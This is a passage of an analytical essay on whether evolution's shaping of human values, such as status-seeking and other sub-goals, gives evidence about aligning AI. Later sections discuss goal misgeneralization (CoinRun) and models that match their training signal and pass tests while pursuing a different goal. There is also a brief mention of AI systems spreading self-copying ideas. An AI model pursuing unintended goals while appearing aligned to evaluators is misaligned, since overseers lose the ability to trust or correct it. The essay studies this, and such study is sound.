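Our approval of our own values is almost no evidence that they are good, because most creatures that can approve of anything would probably approve of their own values, whether or not those values were good. Our approval therefore gives almost no support to the claim that evolution did well by giving us good values.

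We might try to avoid this problem by choosing a more neutral standard, such as whatever the true moral theory recommends. Dale and Saad consider this goal for AI and reply that choosing it would itself require a moral judgement, and the most ambitious debunking argument calls that judgement into question too.

They don't claim that this argument succeeds. They call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial", and say that those aimed at all our values at once are arguably the least plausible. Other versions are aimed at only some values, such as our desire for retribution or our preference for our own species. These leave us with other evolved values by which to judge the ones in question. Evolution could fail that test, but passing it would show only that values with a common origin are consistent with each other.

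Street's solution is that moral facts depend on our attitudes. If we had evolved different attitudes, different things would have been right. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where nobody worries that a whole society might be wrong about its own table manners. This view protects our values from debunking arguments, but it also means we can't credit evolution with hitting a target, because whatever attitudes it gave us would have determined what was right.

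### From evolution to a single lifetime

In the thread under Pope's post, Turner agreed that most runs of evolution wouldn't produce human values. But he thought the objection was about the wrong process. He is interested in the one that takes place within each person's life, as reward circuitry and learning turn experience into values. He and Pope want a theory of how human values form that is good enough to show which parts of that process an AI would need. They don't want to imitate evolution and hope for the best.

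Pope has defended this change of subject at length. On his account, evolution never set our values directly. It built a learning process and reward circuitry, and these produce a person's values from that person's experiences. If *V* stands for someone's values, *G* for the genome that builds the learning process and circuitry, *U* for upbringing and *E* for evolution, then

P(*V* | *G*, *U*, *E*) = P(*V* | *G*, *U*)

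Once we know someone's genome and upbringing, we learn nothing more about what they will value from how the genome evolved. An AI's values come from the learning process, source of reward and training environment that its developers choose. Pope thinks this is much more like a childhood than like the evolution of a species. There have also been billions of childhoods, whereas the human species evolved only once. He once roughly estimated how much weight each kind of evidence should get when we think about how training shapes goals, giving human learning about 66%, evolution about 4%, and everything else, including economics and current results in machine learning, about 30%.

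This is a good reply, because it replaces one shot with many and picks a process more like the one that developers use. But it also moves the luck somewhere else. If we hold upbringing fixed, the chance that evolution leads to values *V* is

P(*V* | *E*) = Σ P(*V* | *G*, *U*) × P(*G* | *E*)

with the sum taken over all the genomes that evolution might have reached. Pope studies the first term for the genome we actually have. The second-bullet objection now applies to the second term, because evolution might have given us different circuitry.

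Suppose that 95% of people with ordinary human reward circuitry grow up to care about others. If 90% of all other workable designs would also produce agents that care about others, AI developers would need little luck to find one. If only one in a thousand would, developers would have to copy the human design closely without yet knowing which features matter. We can estimate the first figure from billions of childhoods, but they don't directly show how other designs would turn out. One of Pope's critics argued similarly that reward circuitry hardly varies between people, and that searching for a version suitable for an AI would look a lot like evolution.

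### Changing the circuitry

Pope and Turner answer that human values survive large changes to the circuitry. Their best example is people blind from birth, who get none of the innate rewards that depend on sight and whose brains put the visual cortex to other uses. Evolution probably couldn't have prepared a backup for them, because blindness would have been such a handicap to our ancestors. Yet as far as anyone can tell, blind people care about others as much as sighted people do.

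Blind people's normal concern for others is evidence against the idea that values depend on every detail of the circuitry. The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising such concern would be if values were fragile. It might not be very surprising, because blind children still hear voices, feel touch, and grow up among people with ordinary values. Suppose the chance that blind people would have normal concern for others is 95% if values are robust and 50% if they are fragile. The Bayes factor in favor of robustness is then only 1.9.

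The example also needs to be chosen without regard to its outcome. A participant in another discussion mentioned sociopaths, whose reward circuitry may differ from other people's and lead them to very different values. Someone who already knows how both groups turned out can cite blind people as evidence that values are robust, or sociopaths as evidence that they are fragile. A fairer test would first list conditions that alter innate rewards, such as blindness, deafness and an inability to feel pain, and then check how many of them leave concern for others intact.

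In the thread under Pope's post, Turner also asks readers to imagine a version of themselves who grew up with the inner rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. Turner thinks the two would mostly get along, and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with bunnies and another with spiders. On a more traditional view, human values are like one enormously complicated formula, and a small mistake in copying it would ruin the future. On Pope's theory, they result from bargaining among many fairly simple brain circuits, so changing the strength of a few changes the bargain only a little.

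Nobody has tried the swap, so for now it illustrates the theory without testing it. The swap is also mild, since both versions of you still like people and neither much minds what the other does in its own part of the galaxy. If we instead swapped the rewards for hearing a child laugh and hearing a child scream, you wouldn't want to give your double half the galaxy. The theory would have to explain why some swaps matter so much more than others, and developers would need to know this before they chose an AI's rewards.

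Collman feared that many sets of values might do equally well under human conditions, and might even lead to similar behaviour. The best world according to one set could still be nearly worthless according to another. People also shape the world they grow up in, so small differences at the start could compound. He wondered about running a toy model of evolution twice and checking how much the creatures from the first run would approve of the second run's world.

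### What the reward circuitry is aiming at

If human values are an inner alignment failure within a single lifetime, they must have failed to match something. Turner and Collman argued about what that was.

In the thread under Pope's post, Turner imagines a crude circuit that responds when he is hungry and tastes sugar. If he meets only one source of sweet taste while his values are forming, he learns to like that source, whether it is lollipops, chocolate or electrical stimulation of his taste buds. Turner concludes that the objective encoded in the circuit is to maximise its own activity. People who would refuse to wirehead don't share that objective, so they are misaligned with their own reward system.

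Collman thought the circuitry's objective was whatever behaviour it tends to produce. Evolution favoured rewards that worked given how people responded to them, regardless of what would happen if people tried to maximise them. He set two requirements for misalignment: we must expect the agent to end up maximising some quantity under the conditions in which it learns, and it must stop doing so when those conditions change. He didn't think humans met the first requirement.

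Collman's definition makes success almost automatic. If the lollipop-lover and the chocolate-lover both do what their circuitry tends to produce, then both count as successes. Turner's target has the advantage of not depending on what the child ends up liking. But like fitness, it is a goal we have little reason to expect the agent to adopt. Turner himself says that a program trained with rewards isn't necessarily trying to maximise reward.

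So neither account gives a target that learning could have been expected to hit but missed. Collman guessed that this wouldn't matter much to the broader argument, and he seems to be right. Pope could say that reward and learning produced human values without calling the result a failure, and researchers would have just as much reason to study how those values formed.

### Billions of shots or one

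Pope has also used the number of human beings to argue that the human process is reliable. Even if 300 million people would destroy the world given unlimited power, a figure he thinks is far too high, more than 95% of people would not. He would consider an alignment method promising if developers had tested it billions of times on AI systems with human-level abilities and it had led to values compatible with our survival more than 95% of the time.

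Nobody has ever had unlimited power, so the 95% is a guess about what people would do with it. If creatures care about their own kind, "compatible with humanity's survival" is also the target that humans are most likely to hit.

Even if the figure is right, its value depends on what we want to learn. Each child is a new trial of how human children turn out when human beings raise them. But all those children share nearly the same brain and nearly the same rewards, so they provide very little evidence about how learning minds turn out in general. Similarly, if a thousand cooks learn from the same training manual and come to love butter, we learn a lot about the effects of that manual but very little about the effects of others.

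Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* results all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, their average is only as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. Here, *ρ* is the share of the variation in values that comes from differences between designs and not from differences between individuals who share a design. If *ρ* is 0, seven billion people count as seven billion shots. If it is 0.1, they count as about ten, and if it is 0.5, they count as two. We can't estimate *ρ* from human beings alone, because they are all examples of one design.

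Pope concedes that people cover only a small part of the possibilities, but replies that human evolution covers even less. That is a good reason to pay more attention to childhood than to evolution, though both could still be weak evidence about AI.

### Targets that someone could have named in advance

Some of the things people value might serve as an independent specification, even though "human values" can't. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* suggests that we can explain much of our niceness with the work of Brian Skyrms, who has written two books on how cooperation evolves. Genes spread locally, so a creature that helps its neighbours often helps other helpers.

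Suppose that helping costs 1 unit of fitness and gives the other creature 3. Let *p* be the share of helpers in the population, and let *r* measure how much creatures tend to meet their own type. A helper meets another helper with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a non-helper meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. The difference between their average gains is

3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − 1 − 3(1 − *r*)*p* = 3*r* − 1

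so helping spreads if *r* is greater than one third. We can work this out without looking at a single human being, and it rules something out, because creatures that meet at random should not become helpful in this way.

"Some willingness to help neighbours" is therefore an independent specification, and humans meet it. But it falls far short of the full range of human values, and it again describes xs that help other xs. The commenter who brought up Skyrms doubts that the explanation applies to a powerful AI, which would have very little reason to treat its actions as correlated with ours. Another commenter replies that this kind of explanation covers why evolution kept the machinery that makes people nice, but engineers need to know how that machinery works.

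Another possible target, drawn from Pope and Turner's interest in minds that care about real things, is a mind that cares about the world and not only about its own rewards. We can ask whether a learning machine would meet this target without first checking what people care about, and people could have missed it by turning out to be wireheaders, who care only about their rewards. However, the target is extremely broad, since caring about dogs, stamps, gods or conquest would all have counted. Human beings show that reward and learning *can* give a mind goals about the world. This is the most secure part of Pope and Turner's argument, but we can learn almost nothing from it about which goals another mind would get.

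Pope tries to derive something more specific. The brain circuits that process information about dogs will keep being used only if there are still dogs, so he expects them to push us towards a future with dogs. Many such circuits together would make us want a varied future that keeps much of the present, and we would come to value new things as we formed new circuits to deal with them. Most simple goals don't lead to anything like this. If the theory implies a taste for variety, someone could have named variety as a target in advance.

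But Pope already knew that people like variety. If people had longed for sameness, a similar theory could perhaps have explained that longing as their circuits protecting a familiar routine. The second-bullet reply adds that variety is too loose a target, because most complicated sets of wants lead to complicated worlds, and most of those worlds would be worthless to us. According to the reply, it is hard to get the kinds of variety that people care about, even though *some* variety is easy to get.

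Another critic doubts that human values have been stable. On this view, people change as their circumstances do, and we look back and call the parts that stayed the same "our values". Our ancestors wanted sex and children together. Contraception separated the two, and many people now think the result fits what humans always wanted, but they are judging by today's values.

Pope and Turner's side replied by imagining various pills that change people's values in ways they fully understand beforehand. Hardly anyone would take a pill that turned them into a murderer. This is a better test, because people judge the new values by the ones they already hold. But it covers only changes that people can foresee, and nobody offered the contraceptive pill as a way to change people's values.

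## Social status and other sub-goals as targets

Social status is a narrower target than human values, and people could have turned out not to care about it. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that natural selection did very well at getting people to pursue status. The blogger dynomight applied the same idea to a list of sub-goals, simpler aims such as avoiding hunger that helped our ancestors reproduce.

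### Tyre's claim about status

Tyre is impressed by how much people have to learn before they can seek status. High standing may depend on money in one group, military success in another and widely cited papers in a third. A genome can't specify these markers of status in advance. Yet people in every culture learn to recognise high standing, and many plan for decades to get it, in careers their ancestors could not have imagined.

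Tyre suggests two reasons why evolution might have given us a desire for status and not for fitness. In ancestral conditions, people who wanted status may have left more descendants than people who wanted fitness would have. Or the desire for status may have been easier to build into a brain. Both explanations hold only if evolution did build in a desire for status.

Tyre worries about "drawing the target around where the arrow landed." For example, suppose our ancestors wanted both the esteem of the thirty people they lived with and the seat nearest the fire. If modern people had kept only the first desire, we would call it "the desire for status" and say it had survived perfectly. A commenter asked Tyre how he could tell a goal that had carried over well from one that modern life had cut down or distorted. He answered "Eye-balling it?" and hoped other readers would help.

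Some readers suggested that the desire for status does misfire in modern conditions, for example when people argue on internet forums, master an obscure hobby or play the hero in a computer game. These are misfires if status means only standing in the wider community, but not if it includes standing among fellow hobbyists, and Tyre had not said which he meant.

### Objections to the claim

One critic replied that any agent with coherent goals will show some pattern in them. If people survived long enough to study a finished AI system, they could find a pattern in its goals too, but this would be little comfort if the system treated them badly. On this view, the difficult part of alignment is choosing the pattern. Another critic imagined an AI that happens to start wanting paperclips and gets better at pursuing them with every training step. Its developers could call this a surprising success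 only if they had picked paperclips beforehand.

Tyre agreed that evolution failed at its own "alignment goal", and that success with status would not make the failure any smaller. He still thought status was evidence about whether goals carry over to new conditions. This is a claim about how long a goal lasts, and a goal can last even if nobody aimed at it. But Tyre noticed status because it had lasted, so to estimate how often goals last, he would also need to count the ones that didn't.

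Other readers asked why Tyre had singled out status when romantic love, curiosity, altruism, eating and breastfeeding had carried over too. One thought these examples made his case stronger. They would if somebody had first listed our ancestors' motives and then checked how many survived, but these readers, like Tyre, picked motives that had survived.

Tyre answered that most of these motives are drives, not goals. A curious woman reads whatever interests her, but she doesn't usually plan her life to be as curious as possible. Some people do plan their lives around prestige. If Tyre is right about how people plan, that is a reason to choose status whether or not it has lasted.

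A further objection is that status is so vague that a wide range of behaviour can be counted as pursuing it. Fitness has a precise definition, so we can easily see when people neglect it. One commenter said that Tyre was "counting up" with status and "counting down" with fitness. Those who argue that evolution failed to make people pursue fitness emphasise the mismatches, although many people arrange their lives around having children. Tyre emphasises the cases where people do pursue status, although many put great effort into a video-game character or into following Taylor Swift, with little benefit to themselves. He relies partly on the economist Robin Hanson, who explains a great deal of behaviour by status-seeking and by the desire to associate with high-status people. In *Status Explains Lots*, Hanson uses status to explain why schools have prestigious teachers and rank their students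 in public. If both seeking status and admiring it count as evidence for the theory, then the behaviour of a pop star and that of her fans both support it.

Another critic imagined using the theory that people seek status to predict whether a man will see his friends or work late. Either choice can be explained afterwards, because good friends are a mark of status and working late can be a way to seek a promotion. A defender replied that the theory still predicts something, because most of the things the man could do would not raise his status.

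The defender is right if the list of status-raising activities is short. Suppose the man has 100 ways to spend his evening and ten of them would raise his standing. If he chooses one of the ten 60% of the time, each such choice favours the status theory over random choice by a factor of 6. If we define "status" so broadly that fifty count, the factor is at most 2, even if he chooses one of the fifty every time.

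A more sympathetic commenter thought that status was a real pattern in human life, covering work, play, love and friendship, but that Tyre had the order backwards. Our genes lead us to seek various things, and we then call those things "human status". With slightly different genes, we would have sought something else and called that human status. The commenter also considered a broader kind of status that covers all animals and could be described without looking at people, but people don't pursue that kind. For example, the commenter learned that being groomed is a sign of status in some primates, and didn't want to be groomed more often as a result. The commenter concluded that human status and human genes had shaped each other, and compared this to "Claude", the character that Anthropic trains its AI models to play.

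Tyre counts the modern world as a new environment in which the desire for status might have failed, but it may also be a weaker test than it looks, because people who wanted status built it. Another commenter pointed out that we design schools, armies and companies around status, with ranks, titles and ceremonies, because this motivates people effectively. We may therefore learn less from the fact that the desire for status persisted.

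Finally, status may be useful for getting almost anything else a person wants. One commenter attributed to Jacob Cannell the view that status is a proxy for "empowerment", or influence over the future. Even an agent that wanted only to collect stamps would benefit from having people defer to it. If most sets of goals would lead a clever social animal to seek status, then our seeking it is little evidence that evolution gave us status as a goal. Tyre agreed that this undercuts his argument, since evolution might have made us want things in general and also made us good at finding ways to get them. The commenter who said Tyre had the order backwards denied that status was only a means, and claimed that people seek it even when this loses them influence and other things they want. If someone measured this and found it to be true, it would be good evidence, because an agent that wanted status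 only as a means would give it up as soon as it stopped being useful.

### Planning for an abstract concept

Tyre later called his post badly written and tried again in a comment on *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. This time he argued against an explanation of why evolution failed to make us want fitness. The explanation is that evolution can only give an animal desires for things close to its senses, such as sweet tastes or smooth skin, and that our ancestors had no concept of fitness for evolution to attach a desire to.

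Tyre offers status as a counterexample. A man attracted by signs of youth and health in a woman usually stays attracted after learning that she is infertile, so his desire seems to be for the signs themselves. Tyre can't list similar signs for status. People work hard for a reputation on internet forums where they never see each other's faces, so they can't be seeking only certain looks or tones of voice. Tyre concludes that evolution can sometimes get a brain to learn an abstract concept and then use its full intelligence to pursue it.

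This version needs only one clear case, so what matters is whether Tyre has described it correctly. One commenter said that Tyre had run together four different things:

- being motivated by a model of the world and not only by sensations
- making explicit plans over months or years
- having motives that fit together into a single purpose
- aiming precisely at something that we can specify on other grounds

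The commenter thought that status-seeking showed the first two, but that these are common and also appear when people plan to have children. The last two are rare, and the commenter doubted that status-seeking showed either. Most people have a collection of motives related to status, and nobody had defined status well enough to check whether those motives aim at it. Yudkowsky's argument that evolution gave us many scattered desires is mainly about the last two, so Tyre's example does not refute most of it.

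### Byrnes's simpler drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social motives and what this means for AI, doubts that people have a single concept of status. Suppose Bob wants to be a movie star, Alice wants to be a classical musician, and Carol wants to sit with the popular children at lunch. We can say that all three are seeking status, but Bob may not know the word or see any connection between his wish and the others. Even if Bob wants stardom one day and a seat with the popular children the next, his brain need not link the two desires, because each can seem desirable when he imagines it.

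Tyre replied that people steer towards prestige in such varied settings that some concept, perhaps one they can't put into words, must be guiding their plans. Byrnes answered with the example of a caveman called Oog, who plans carefully to get meat on some days and vegetables on others. If Oog's culture treated these as unrelated activities, as we treat eating and dancing, he would still eat regularly without having any concept of eating. So consistent behaviour doesn't prove that the agent has a concept matching our description of the behaviour.

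Byrnes proposes that evolution built in something simpler, which he calls Approval Reward in *Social drives 2*. It works roughly like this:

1. Another person, especially a friend or someone I admire, has a good or bad feeling while thinking about me.
2. My brain detects this and produces a reward or a punishment.
3. Through ordinary learning, I find out what earns approval where I live, and come to want it.
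4. The reward also responds to thoughts, so I get a faint version of it by imagining that my friends can see me.

Step 4 helps explain the forums. People learn about approval face to face, but the reward then extends to situations with a similar meaning. Byrnes guesses that a typical person imagines being seen this way perhaps 10,000 times a day. The theory also explains why the signs of status vary so much, since people who enjoy whatever their friends admire can compete over almost anything.

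Byrnes thinks this method works for approval because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept. It would not work for fitness, which nobody can observe in their own lifetime. In *Social status part 2/2*, he criticises evolutionary psychologists who see people leading or imitating others and propose an innate drive for exactly that behaviour. He compares such behaviour to not playing with loaded guns, which people learn during their lives without needing an evolved fear of guns.

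Byrnes's account is still speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons that he thinks mark other people as friends or enemies. His account also predicts much the same behaviour as the theory that people seek prestige itself. If I enjoy giving Zoe good news, I may be pleased that she will admire me or simply pleased that she is happy with me. Byrnes considers this a minor dispute. As with Fodor's inseparable traits, we can't settle it until we find a case where the two motives would lead to different behaviour.

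If people abandoned their real friends for AI companions that flattered them, Byrnes's theory could easily explain it, whereas Tyre would seem to have been wrong about status. But someone could then say that "status" had always meant feeling admired, so the desire had carried over perfectly. Byrnes suspects that the question of whether Approval Reward aims exactly at status is "a bit ill-defined" for this reason.

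Byrnes also distinguishes between a concept that a particular brain represents and one that an observer uses to describe its behaviour. Tyre's evidence shows that the observer's concept fits the behaviour. People who hope to build safe AI care more about the concepts that the agent itself represents, because an agent that explicitly represents a goal is probably more likely to keep pursuing it when it makes unfamiliar plans.

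### Whether research on status supplies a target

Psychologists and anthropologists have defined status more carefully than Tyre did. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, divides it into dominance, which a person gets through force and threats, and prestige, which others grant to people with useful skills or knowledge.

We can derive both dominance and prestige without first asking what modern people want. If two animals repeatedly compete for food, both can lose by fighting every time, so selection can favour a rule under which one of them gives way. This leads to a ranking, and the animals at the top eat better. Prestige depends on learning from others. If people can copy a skilled hunter only by spending time near him, they have a reason to offer him respect and favours in return. He benefits from this, so selection can favour a desire to be someone others want to copy. According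 to this theory, prestige became important as humans learned more from each other, so animals that learn little from each other should have much less of it.

Zeng and colleagues reanalysed 46 studies from 33 non-industrial societies to see whether people with higher status have more surviving children. They measured dominance in men by physical strength and size, and prestige by hunting success. The link with surviving children was 0.18 for dominance and 0.30 for prestige, on a scale close to an ordinary correlation, so dominance accounts for about 3% of the variation in the number of surviving children and prestige for about 8%.

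These links are real, but the measures are indirect. More of a good hunter's children may survive because they eat more meat, whether or not anybody respects him. Even if high standing does lead to more children, this shows only that selection could have favoured a desire for standing, not that people have such a desire or that evolution would produce it again.

The research also divides Tyre's target, status, into dominance and prestige. Members of the same group largely agree about who is dominant, but in one study the correlation between dominance and prestige was only 0.03 to 0.12. If a man can count as successful by being either feared or admired, status is a broader target than either one alone. Byrnes thinks different drives lead people to seek dominance and prestige. In a comment under *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he says that a typical sociopath gets very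 little Approval Reward and so cares little about prestige, but may still have a strong desire to dominate. Researchers could test this, because if evolution had given us a single goal of status, we would expect the two desires to weaken together.

Other definitions of status change what counts as seeking it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) define status as being respected and admired. They distinguish it from inclusion, which is being liked and accepted, and from power, which can involve force. By their definition, the man who sees his friends because he enjoys being liked is seeking inclusion, so he no longer counts as a hit for status. Byrnes defines status as a shared understanding of how much someone can lead without others pushing back. His proposed drive to feel "liked / admired" covers parts of both status and inclusion.

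Wording can also affect the results. A survey of several large societies found that people thought threatening traits had little or no effect on "social influence" once the researchers allowed for helpful ones. Zeng and colleagues report follow-up studies in which that phrase mainly made people think of prestige, and some translations had used the local word for "prestige". A reanalysis found that dominance did matter, though less than prestige. Joey Cheng led that follow-up work and co-wrote the review, so this is one side's account of the dispute.

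Claims about status-seeking also differ in how much status they say people want. *The psychological foundations and socioecological variability of human social status* distinguishes the desire to reach the top from the desire to avoid the bottom, and recommends testing claims about both in a wide range of societies. Tyre speaks of people "maximizing" status. Someone who stops trying to rise once he is safely in the middle doesn't fit that description, but he does fit the claim that people avoid the bottom.

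The research could supply an independent specification if researchers chose one definition and kept to it. They could define prestige as respect that people freely give to someone whose skills they know, and predict that people will pay more for a little of it than for a lot of praise from a machine. That prediction could turn out to be wrong. In rich societies with few children, studies find that men with more income and wealth have at most slightly more children than other men, and that the link for women varies and is often negative. The desire for status may well have lasted in these societies, but it no longer increases reproduction much.

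### Dynomight's rule for choosing sub-goals

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight proposes counting only durable sub-goals that were strongly tied to reproduction in ancestral conditions, so that people can't choose whatever goals they like. He compares two arguments. One is that modern people are well aligned to watch short videos on their phones, so it can't be hard to align people to do this. The other is the same argument about avoiding starvation. He accepts the second but rejects the first, because its goal is chosen to fit what people already do.

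The rule does separate the two cases. We don't need to know anything about modern people to work out that animals indifferent to starving would leave few descendants. Nobody could work out in the same way that people would watch videos on their phones. But watching them would pass if someone described it as "learning what other people are doing", which probably did help our ancestors. So the rule also needs to limit how broadly we can describe a sub-goal.

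The word "durable" could also cause problems. It may mean that a sub-goal mattered steadily throughout our ancestors' history, which we can check without looking at people today. But if it means that the sub-goal has lasted until now, only successes will qualify under the rule.

Avoiding starvation is also an easy target. An agent that wants almost anything in the future has a reason to stay alive, and a species that didn't mind starving would have died out before we could study it. We would therefore expect people to avoid starvation whether evolution was good or bad at giving them particular goals.

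Dynomight took his list of sub-goals from Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, psychologists who based their 2010 model of human motives on how each motive relates to reproduction. He then gave each sub-goal a score, which he says he made up, from 0 (modern people ignore it) to 10 (they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did).

| Sub-goal | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 | People still avoid hunger and cold, but many eat badly |
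| Self-protection | 9 | People avoid violence and drowning, but could do more about risks such as traffic |
| Affiliation | 6 | Many adults could have more friends with moderate effort, but don't try |
| Status and esteem | 10 | Interest seems undiminished, and may even have grown |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology offers substitutes, but interest remains very high |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Hard to compare with life in tribal bands |
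| Parenting | 7 | Birth rates are falling, but people go to great lengths to have children |

Dynomight's scores for the sub-goals average 8.2. He expects other people's scores to differ, but thinks most would agree that we still pursue these sub-goals fairly well. That may be right, but each score compares modern people with ancestors whose motives nobody measured, and he admits he is highly unsure of his score for keeping a mate.

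The scores also depend on whether substitutes count against them. Dynomight marks affiliation down because television may take the place of friends. One of his readers thinks that people resist substitutes for what matters most to them. Most people would happily eat sweets with no calories but would be horrified by the idea of raising a fake child or taking a pill to get the feelings of parenthood. Some birds, by contrast, neglect their own eggs to care for enormous fake ones. The reader concludes that people have done surprisingly well. Both views seem plausible, and favouring either can move several of the scores by two or three points.

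Culture may partly explain why people want children. Dynomight suspects that he would want children less if he had grown up among people who looked down on having them, and that birth rates would be even lower if parents didn't pass on their values. This worries him about AI. Developers can choose what to train a system for, but if AI systems passed ideas to each other, the ideas that spread best might be ones that encouraged the systems to copy themselves.

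Dynomight divides evolution's task into two parts: breaking fitness down into sub-goals, and getting us to pursue them. He thinks evolution did the second part remarkably well but failed at the first, because the sub-goals give us no reason to care about donating sperm or eggs. Yet one Dutch sperm donor may have about 1,000 biological children. He also considers the view that birth rates are falling mainly because we don't care enough about parenting, which would mean evolution failed at the second part. A childless man could be evidence of either failure, depending on how broadly we describe parenting.

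### Whether an unaimed success counts for more than an aimed one

The problem with judging evolution's aim by sub-goals is that, according to Dynomight, evolution never optimised for any of them. A man who was very good at making attractive people laugh but never had children would not have passed on his talent.

He answers that successes and failures should count differently. If evolution made us avoid rotting smells without targeting that behavior, targeting it would surely have worked at least as well. We can't conclude much from evolution's failure to give us some sub-goal, because the sub-goal may not have mattered.

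Trying to get a result usually makes it more likely, but not always. When researchers bred plants for large leaves, the leaves got smaller, because neighbouring plants affect each other's growth. Many of our sub-goals, including status, also depend on other people. A breeder who chose only the most admired person in each village as a parent might get people who were good at making their neighbours look bad.

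People who ate rotten meat got sick, so selection favored a dislike of the smell, perhaps as strongly as a breeder could have. The example of rotting smells is therefore not really a case of success without aiming either. We can infer from it that strong selection for avoiding rot can produce animals that avoid rot, but not that a process would succeed without such pressure.

A more serious problem arises when we collect the successes and set the failures aside. If a success makes us more confident that evolution is good at giving animals goals, a failure must make us at least slightly less confident. Suppose that evolution gives us any one sub-goal, without aiming at it, with probability 10% if goals are easy to instil and 2% if they are hard. A success then has a Bayes factor of 0.10/0.02 = 5 in favour of "easy". A failure has a factor of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so dynomight is right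 that a single failure says little. But if we look at twenty sub-goals and find one success and nineteen failures, the combined factor, treating the sub-goals as independent, is

5 × (0.90/0.98)^19 ≈ 0.99

The one success and the nineteen failures cancel almost exactly, so together they provide almost no evidence either way. Someone who reported only the success would wrongly claim a factor of 5.

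### Whether the list itself contains hindsight

We therefore need to know what was on the list before anyone checked it for successes. Kenrick and colleagues had theoretical reasons for each sub-goal, which is much better than choosing seven things modern people enjoy. But psychologists have drawn up lists of human motives by studying living people since at least Maslow's hierarchy of needs in 1943. If our ancestors had a strong motive that has since disappeared, nobody would have noticed it in a modern person and asked how it related to reproduction.

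The missing motives could change the average a lot. The seven scores add up to 57.5, which gives an average of 8.2. If our ancestors had twelve important sub-goals and the other five have faded completely, scoring 0 each, the average would be 57.5/12, or about 4.8, even if every score in the table was correct. Nobody knows how many such motives there were, if any.

The headings may also have been chosen with hindsight. For parenting, dynomight's version of the list uses "nurture cute things", which fits people who adopt children as well as those who have their own. "Raise as many surviving children as you can" would follow just as naturally from the theory but score much lower, because a parent with one carefully planned child would fit it badly.

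A biologist could draw up a fairer list of sub-goals by starting from the problems that any long-lived social ape with helpless infants has to solve. She would define what counts as pursuing each sub-goal before looking at how people live now. Studies of present-day foragers could help her estimate how strongly our ancestors pursued each one, although foragers' motives may have changed since then too.

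## Targets in the training of AI models

Unlike the people who judge natural selection, AI developers can write down their target before the process starts, and some publish it. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. These documents don't settle who chose the target and when, because people use the word "target" for four different things in AI training, and a model can match one while missing another.

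### Four things called the target

Suppose the restaurant owner starts to worry about her customers' health. She puts up a notice telling the cook, who still loves butter, to serve food that is good for people. But she still corrects him based on how much food comes back on the plates, and once a year she sends an inspector to taste the soup.

| What people call the target | In the restaurant | In AI training |
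|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The notice on the wall | A constitution or model specification |
| Training signal | Food left on the plates | The loss, or a reward for each answer or finished task |
| Tests | The inspector's visit | Evaluations before release |
| What the agent pursues | Butter | Whatever the model steers towards, including in unfamiliar situations |

The plates are empty and the soup is excellent, so the owner may well believe that the cook follows the notice.

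Natural selection had no counterpart to a developer's specification or tests. It had only fitness, which corresponds to the training signal, and it produced animals that pursue goals. So the most we can learn from evolution is how an agent's goals follow from the signal that shaped it. Developers can also go wrong by rewarding something other than what their specification describes, or by testing for the wrong thing.

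Yudkowsky argues that evolution shaped us to want honey and roast gazelle, and we ended up wanting ice cream. His example mixes up evolution's selection of brains with the learning that happens within a lifetime. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope explains that ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt left more descendants, so selection favoured brains that reward eating them. Ice cream sets off that reward, which makes the person eating it more inclined to eat it again. Within one lifetime, the brain's reward is the training signal, and a taste for ice cream matches it very well. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another trained program, and its makers don't know exactly what it favours.

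### One training record, two targets

Even a perfect match between a model's behaviour and its training signal does not show what goal the model pursues. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in their 2022 paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles from left to right. The program earned a reward when the character touched a coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. When they then moved the coin elsewhere, the character still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

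A program that pursues coins and one that pursues the right-hand end would have produced the same training record, so the Bayes factor between them is 1, however long the training lasts. Moving the coin can tell them apart. If a coin-seeker would miss a moved coin 5% of the time through clumsiness, and an end-seeker would run past it 80% of the time, a single miss favours the end-seeker by a factor of 16.

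The target in this experiment was set before training began, when the reward for the coin was programmed. But Langosco's team deliberately arranged the levels so that two goals would earn the same reward. The experiment shows that a capable program can come out of training with the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens. When the team moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the program missed it less often.

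Another of their experiments is harder to score. They trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. Whether that counts as a hit depends on whether the target was "the yellow thing" or "the line", and the training signal fits both. The case of the frog and the lead pellets is ambiguous in the same way.

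### Whether training can aim at human values

The CoinRun program was tiny by current standards, and its only information about coins was how they looked on a screen. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Pope thinks this makes human values an unusually easy target for training.

He was answering a podcast interview from 2023, in which Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent could point a mind in any chosen direction. His test case was an AI that makes a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope's reply runs roughly as follows:

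1. The more examples of a behaviour the data contain, the more easily training instils it.
2. The data contain almost no examples of people copying strawberries, but a great many of people acting on human values, helping each other and supervising machines.
3. Evolution could adjust only our learning process and rewards, and our ancestors had no concept of fitness for those rewards to attach to. Gradient descent changes a model's values directly, and the model has a concept of human values while this is going on.
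4. So training can aim at human values, even if it can't aim at every goal we might name.

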